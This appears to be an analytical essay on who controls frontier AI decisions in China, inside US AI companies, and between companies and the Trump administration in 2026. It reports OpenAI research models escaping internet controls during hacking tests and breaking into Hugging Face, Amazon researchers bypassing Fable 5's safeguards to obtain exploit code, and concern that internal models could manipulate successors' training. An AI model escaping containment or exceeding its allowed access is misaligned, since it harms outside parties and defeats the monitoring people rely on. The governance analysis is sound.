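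The opposing view is that Xi has ended much of this bargaining. Susan Shirk, another American political scientist, wrote in 2018 of a return to "personalistic rule" in China. Xi has moved decisions from the ministries to party commissions, several of which he chairs, and his anti-corruption campaigns have made it dangerous to obstruct him. On this view, ministries still quarrel, but they stop once they know what Xi wants.

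The history of data policy fits the first theory. In 2023 Beijing created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to open up the data that large technology companies keep to themselves. Asia Society reports that companies resisted even early efforts to list what data they held. Responsibility for frontier risk also fits the theory, because the cyberspace, industry, science and security bodies all have a claim to it and none has become the lead.

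If the Financial Times account is right, the Manus case supports the second theory. Xi's commission gave its opinion first, several agencies then took up the case, and the deal was blocked within four months, even though some officials worried that harsh measures would frighten the technology sector. The public record alone is less clear, because it shows one ministry listing possible offences and a different body banning the deal on other grounds. That could reflect bargaining, or officials looking for a legal way to stop the deal after Xi had made up his mind.

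The two theories can be reconciled. If Xi keeps the ministries in competition, they need him to settle their disputes, so fragmentation gives him power. But a question he has not taken up can go unresolved for years. I therefore expect Beijing to act quickly against a sale that looks like China losing an asset to America, and slowly on testing models for dangerous abilities.

A new AI law may show whether that is right. In July 2026 the Politburo called for better governance of AI, and the NDRC spoke of speeding up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. A law that gave one body the power to test frontier models would suggest that Xi had taken up the question. If the law instead left each ministry to act within its existing responsibilities, the bargaining would continue.

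### Cities, founders and experts

Local governments fund much of the routine work of carrying out AI policy. In 2026, Shanghai offers three kinds of voucher to help companies rent computing power to develop or apply models, pay to use other companies' models, and buy training data. The notice on the vouchers from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization cites the national "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Heilongjiang and Hainan have their own "AI Plus" plans, according to Merits & Tree's February digest.

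Cities also compete. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government boasted of more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total. Officials who advertise such numbers have a reason to help local companies through the CAC's procedure.

Founders decide what their companies build. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds the most competent people at all kinds of mental work. The government seems not to have foreseen DeepSeek's success. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither Beijing nor Washington had much idea of the company's innovations before January 2025. He gives no source for this, but he has worked in both countries' technology industries for 35 years.

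Graylin also argues that Chinese companies chose to publish model weights for business reasons. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. ByteDance kept its Doubao chatbot closed. Alibaba's managers disagree about how much to give away, which suggests they are not following a national plan. But the state can overrule founders, as it did with Xiao Hong, and Graylin acknowledges that the government has pressed some leading laboratories to make their models run well on Chinese chips before release.

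China's AI safety experts have less power than the founders of its AI companies. The best-known experts belong to institutions in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, though foreigners sometimes mistake it for China's equivalent of CAISI. Its members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Asia Society stresses that the network convenes its members but does not test models itself, although several members do. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers, have published a framework for managing frontier risks.

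CnAISDA cannot delay a release or negotiate for China, so its influence depends on who listens to its members. Its supporters include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The foreign ministry relies on outside experts such as Xue because it has few of its own. The network can therefore influence what Chinese diplomats say about AI risk, but it has little influence over what the CAC or the NDRC does about it.

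### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

American arguments for speed often assume that China is racing to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines a country as racing to AGI if the goal of getting there before others is the main driver of its decisions about AI. Subsidising AI or having companies that want AGI is not enough to meet this definition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think such a race is under way.

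Most of Beijing's public actions point to a different goal, the widespread use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and they set no date for AGI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that China's strategy increasingly focuses on deploying AI at scale, through cheap, "good enough" models and AI in physical industry, while the American strategy focuses on the most capable models. Graylin agrees, and points to products such as Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users.

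Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists. Shanghai's vouchers pay for developing large models as well as for using them. A secret military programme might also not appear in the public record.

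A more serious problem is that China is short of advanced chips. A government that badly wanted AGI but could not get the hardware might also settle for cheap models and wide use, so the pattern that Graylin and JPMorganChase describe could reflect necessity more than choice. But when Washington allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing made its companies seek approval to buy them, which suggests that choice plays a part. A government that put AGI above everything else would probably have told them to buy as many as they could.

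I think that Beijing's national goal is wide use of AI, and that it lets companies such as DeepSeek pursue the frontier largely for their own reasons. That could change quickly, because the companies already have the researchers and the state can redirect them. Signs of a change would include the government moving scarce chips from many companies to one or two laboratories, or forbidding those laboratories from publishing the weights of their best models.

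## Who has the final say inside an AI company?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive, alone or with one colleague, decides whether to release a model that safety staff consider dangerous. Google, Meta and xAI publish less about their procedures, but at each a parent company or a founder has the votes to overrule everyone else. Boards also have powers. OpenAI's directors used theirs to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

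The table shows who approves each step, as far as the companies' policies and filings reveal it.

| Company | Large training run | Internal deployment | Public release | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not public for most runs | Chief executive or a delegate, for major new agents; otherwise not public | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board and its safety committee |
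| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, where the safety policy applies | The same two, for the riskiest models; otherwise not public | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Not public | Google executives, after internal review; who signs is not public | Alphabet's chief executive and board; Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through their votes |
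| Meta | Not public | Not public | Company leaders; who signs is not public | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Not public | Not public | Not public | Elon Musk |

The safety policies at OpenAI and Anthropic do not require a board vote before an ordinary training run or release. Directors may still influence a run long before it starts, because boards normally approve a company's largest contracts for chips and data centres.

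### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept full control. Microsoft had no seat on that board despite having committed about $13 billion. OpenAI warned investors that its duty was to its mission and that they might never see a return.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only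 minutes before the public did.

The dismissal was formally final, since no shareholder could outvote the directors. But Brockman resigned the same day, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors.

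The directors never lost their legal authority, but Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and could afford to hire its staff. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left governing an almost empty company while the same people built the same models at Microsoft, outside the non-profit's control. That possibility weakened the safety argument for holding firm as well as the commercial one.

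Employees had several reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had not explained itself. Investors were also about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. It is unclear from the letter which reason mattered most.

The participants still disagree about why the board acted. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman disputed her recollection. WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The episode is therefore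 good evidence about whether a board can remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence about what would happen if directors tried to stop a dangerous model.

### What OpenAI changed

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary from the time, a new Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to executives and the board simultaneously. Executives would make decisions, and the board could reverse them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, welcomed this power because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive.

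The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still lets the board reverse decisions but involves it less regularly. Staff test a model and write up its dangerous abilities. An advisory group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and he can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. Under the 2023 rules, directors would have received every report, but they may now have to ask for one.

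OpenAI (2025) says it created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and that the committee oversees major model releases. Altman was an original member but left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent. OpenAI then named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and promised that executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases.

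In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft got about 27 per cent of the shares but not that right. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the safety committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release.

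Directors could use this power more easily than the one they used in 2023. Staff angry about a delayed model would still have the same employer, chief executive and shares, so they would have less reason to leave together. Two state attorneys general would also have an interest in whether OpenAI obeyed the directors. But when the new structure began, Altman and almost all the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards, so the Foundation could hardly act as an independent check on the company's board.

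### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the dangers of Anthropic's models and whether the benefits justify them. After colleagues criticise the draft, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, hear about the decision afterwards.

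Jared Kaplan took over as the officer from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, and both are co-founders of Anthropic. The second signature may still be useful, since a co-founder can contradict Amodei more safely than most employees can, but Kaplan's stake in the company is very similar to Amodei's.

A company may argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If this *marginal risk* argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve a report themselves. Requiring more approvals here is sensible, because a company that felt itself falling behind would be strongly tempted by the argument. But the officer judges how to interpret the policy, and could probably decide that the argument had played only a minor role.

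Anthropic must get an independent review only when it has heavily redacted a report that covers a "highly capable" model, a standard that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review when that standard isn't met, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

The Trust's main power is a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so the trustees would have to persuade the directors to do it or replace them with people who would. Either could take too long to stop a launch planned for next week. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris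 Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Neither is an AI researcher, unlike Kolter at OpenAI.

Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold power over the company, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a planned stock-market listing. They jointly control a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board, therefore have two of the seven votes.

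The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust if employees vote with them, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Trust's original design, published in 2023 by Anthropic, likewise let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. In a dispute like OpenAI's, Anthropic's staff might therefore be able to use their votes as well as threaten to leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

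### A parent company and two founders

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023. Demis Hassabis leads the combined laboratory and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent, Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

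Under its 2025 safety framework, Google sends plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils for review. It does not publish how those councils vote or who makes the final decision on a release. Pichai answers to Alphabet's directors, and they answer to Google's founders, Page and Brin, who together hold just over half the shareholder votes. Google also designs its own AI chips and owns its data centres, so no outside cloud company could pressure its board as Microsoft pressured OpenAI's.

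Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and special shares with ten votes each give him roughly 60 per cent of the votes. His directors can advise him or resign in protest, but if they dismissed him, he could replace them and take his job back. Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which SpaceX took over in February 2026, because he runs SpaceX and holds most of its votes.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's founders with these two men. All of them have voting power over ordinary shareholders, but Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and do not choose most of the board. Zuckerberg and Musk can each act alone, so either could quickly halt or release a dangerous model without persuading an investor or a trustee. Safety at Meta and xAI therefore depends unusually heavily on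 the judgement of one person at each company.

### Investors, suppliers and staff

Anthropic has limited the votes through which investors usually influence a company. Public shareholders will together have 49.9 per cent of the general votes. Another class of shares, meant mainly for strategic business partners, carries no general votes, according to NDTV Profit.

An investor can also refuse to put in more money. That threat is weak against Anthropic for now, because by Mowshowitz's count the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But Anthropic has promised to spend much more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The higher figure probably includes cloud contracts that are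 not leases. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the leases alone equal about six years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic would normally have to pay rent on buildings it wasn't using, so a long pause would be expensive even if every investor supported it.

The suppliers in these contracts can delay deliveries, favour another customer or refuse to renew. Microsoft has less power over OpenAI than it had in 2023. In October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which made it easier for OpenAI to buy from others. Google supplies Anthropic with chips, owns part of it and competes with it. Suppliers could demand more caution from their customers, but they rarely have a commercial reason to, because they earn more when customers train and run more models.

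Researchers have leverage because they are hard to replace and rivals will pay heavily for them. The 2023 OpenAI staff letter worked because about nine in ten employees signed it and Microsoft offered them jobs. A safety team of thirty people can resign and speak publicly, but the company can usually carry on without it. Departures may also create another competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Sutskever left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. When staff leave because they think a laboratory is careless, those who remain may be less likely to object to the next release.

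Stock-market listings will change these relationships. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had started the process before OpenAI. A listed company must regularly publish its results and main risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic has already warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which should make it harder for them to complain if it does. Employees will be able to sell their shares more easily, so quitting will cost them less. But they will also see the share price every day, and delaying a model could reduce their wealth within hours.

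Going public does not necessarily make a company's board more independent. KSL reports that Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust controls most board seats, so the committee that nominates its directors does not have to be independent. Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee.

### Models that only the company uses

For a public release, product teams prepare the launch, outside partners and sometimes CAISI test the model, and the company publishes the results. A research manager can give a new model to the company's own engineers with far fewer steps. Yet that model may be more capable than any that customers have, operate under fewer restrictions, and have access to the company's code and training systems. Anthropic warns in its policy that a model used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence about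 their safety.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to agents that only OpenAI staff use if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". The company's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. That framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. It names the OpenAI subsidiaries that are legally responsible in the United States and Europe, but not the person who approves a model for internal use.

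Anthropic's rules for internal models rely mostly on review after the fact. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then. A later Risk Report must explain how Anthropic decided to deploy the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic promises to show the full reports to at least 200 employees, who can therefore find out more than outsiders can.

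The law gives outsiders some access. California requires large AI developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use for a state emergency agency. But those summaries depend on what the companies choose to test, and the public does not see them.

In July 2026, decisions that only OpenAI's staff had made harmed people outside the company. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. Such tests, like the everyday use of models for research, take place inside the company without a release decision. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in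 before OpenAI publicly connected it to its own models. OpenAI then said it would discuss the incident with the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group after completing its own review.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is more general. It says the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

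OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and error) and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An employee on call may therefore have to pause a run before the chief executive has heard about it.

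## How do companies and governments change each other's decisions?

In the first half of 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic's models from military work, cancelled an order on testing frontier models, signed a nearly identical order twelve days later, and forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Companies influenced several of these decisions, but they did not all want the same thing.

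### What each side can withhold

Companies know more about frontier models than governments do. Officials need access to a model to test it, and they often need its developers' help to test it well. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the government dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for official testing and research (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

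Companies can also refuse to cooperate, since American testing is voluntary. But some volunteer under pressure. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* cited unnamed company sources who said the leading laboratories were working with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures.

AI companies and chip makers such as Nvidia pay lobbyists and support politicians, as companies in other industries do. A few of their executives can also phone the US president. If one government is unhelpful, the companies can try another. People with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that OpenAI was pressing for AI laws in individual states with the White House's consent, although Trump had earlier threatened states that passed AI laws he disliked.

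Governments are large customers, so they can cancel a contract or forbid their suppliers to use a company's products. They can investigate a company, which takes up its executives' time even if investigators find nothing. Export law lets the US government decide which foreigners may buy advanced chips, and since June 2026 the Commerce Department has claimed a similar power over who may use a model. Data centres need electricity, land and permits, all of which officials can delay. The Chinese government can also pressure individuals, as it reportedly did with the founders of Manus.

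Some of these powers work much faster than others. Delaying a power line may not hurt a company for years, but an export-control letter can take effect as soon as it arrives.

### The order of 21 May

The order grew out of concern about Mythos. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because hackers could misuse it, and had shared it only with the government and selected companies through Project Glasswing. The White House then blocked Anthropic from adding more companies, according to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials examined the growth of its access programme less closely. So by May the government was already influencing who could use one company's best model, without any general rule.

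Under the draft order, a developer could have asked the government whether its model was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold would have been based on classified tests led by the NSA. The developer could then have given officials access up to 90 days before the model's wider release, according to the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The government and chosen partners would have used that time to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. The process was voluntary, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the drafters added a clause to rule out compulsory licensing.

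Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the system. But three unnamed people told Politico (*White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*) that industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, 90 days could put a company that took part behind one that didn't, and CAISI might struggle to test so many models at once.

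On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air.

Most accounts of what happened in between rely on unnamed sources. A White House official told Politico that Sacks had called Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Earlier in the week, Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post reported that calls from all three men had convinced Trump not to sign.

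Musk called this false. He wrote that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", and that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta also disputed the report and said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the president dropped the order, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Both accounts include a conversation with Trump, so the dispute is mainly about timing. Semafor's sources also describe a wider campaign by Musk and others, who won over officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. If Musk didn't know what was in the order, that account is at least partly wrong too.

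Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of" the United States' lead over China. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Both explanations may be true, though a voluntary review could not directly slow a company that declined to take part. Sacks objected because he feared that companies would come to treat the review as a licence, or that a future administration would make it compulsory.

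### What bargaining changed

Trump signed the new version on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls it nearly identical to the leaked draft.

| Provision | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before wider release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Tests of hacking ability | Classified, led by the NSA | Classified; the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" |
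| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
| Coordinating repairs to software flaws | Led by Treasury | Led by Treasury |

The industry officials who had asked for 14 days got most of what they wanted, since 30 days is much closer to 14 than to 90. But the government may get a model more than 30 days before the public does. Under the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer counts the 30 days back from the date it plans to give the model to other trusted partners, who may receive it weeks before ordinary customers.

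Bargaining did not noticeably change which offices were in charge. Commerce and the intelligence agencies had both wanted to lead the testing. The signed order gives the NSA the key decision and only requires the lead agencies to consult Commerce. Treasury kept its role in coordinating software repairs, although a technology industry source had questioned Treasury's expertise in comments to Axios.

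The shorter period may have been enough to change Trump's mind. He was also under pressure from his supporters. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies had urged him to require government testing and approval of powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 87 per cent wanted the government to have the power to block models that threatened national security. Sacks and the other opponents won a short delay and a shorter access period but did not get rid of government testing.

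### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order with a clause against compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The clause applied only to the order's section on frontier models, so it did not limit Commerce's export powers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to the government.

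At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving two of its models to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

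Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later reported that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought better of Fable's safeguards than Lutnick's letter implied.

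The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Asked about the report in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny the report. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the decision because this type of letter does not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick could act quickly because he needed few people to agree, whereas an ordinary export licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review.

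The legal basis for the letter was weak in places. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but restricted nearly all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also argues that someone who sends a question to a model never receives the model itself, and that export officials had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive on 23 June. Anthropic could still sell its older models, and it negotiated to get the new ones back because that was probably faster than waiting for a court.

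On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that the company had also agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on standards and releases for future models (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

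Other companies noticed. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, OpenAI agreed to release it in stages but objected to the practice becoming normal. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June order. Sacks had warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing. He was largely right about the direction of policy, but Commerce moved that way through export law, so dropping the order would not have stopped it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without a settled process, the White House would improvise in a crisis. The order came too late to test their argument, because it gave agencies 60 days to design the process and Lutnick acted after ten.

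### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic reached terms with Commerce in less than three weeks, but its dispute with the Pentagon has lasted much longer. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That September the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic's Claude models be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

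The conflict escalated quickly in early 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion:

- **January:** Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- **24 February:** He met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
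- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a national security system. On 27 August a federal judge there ruled that the Pentagon had used that law unlawfully, and permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of Anthropic under it. The judge found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising them.

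The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao did not need to find that Anthropic had bad motives. They accepted that it might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

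The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. That worry is reasonable for software that soldiers depend on, but it would apply to any supplier that limits how its model behaves. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

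The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

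Hegseth could punish Anthropic but could not get the contract he wanted. His threat was smaller than Lutnick's. The $200 million contract equals little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although losing military contractors' business adds to the cost. Lutnick had cut off every customer of the company's best public model. Lutnick's demand was also easier to accept, because Anthropic already supported testing before release, while Hegseth wanted it to give up two limits that it had defended in public.

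Two months after the Pentagon's designation, the White House was developing guidance to help agencies get around it and adopt Anthropic's new models, Axios reported. Hegseth had made the decision for his own department, and other officials did not necessarily want the same for theirs.

### Captured by industry, or directing it?

The two companies with the strongest models for hacking favoured the draft order, so its cancellation is weaker evidence than it seems that industry has captured the state, meaning that officials serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. Both companies had their own reasons for supporting it. Anthropic already faced informal limits on who could use Mythos, so a published procedure with a time limit might have given it more freedom. A captured government would also probably not have switched off Fable or fought Anthropic in two courts.

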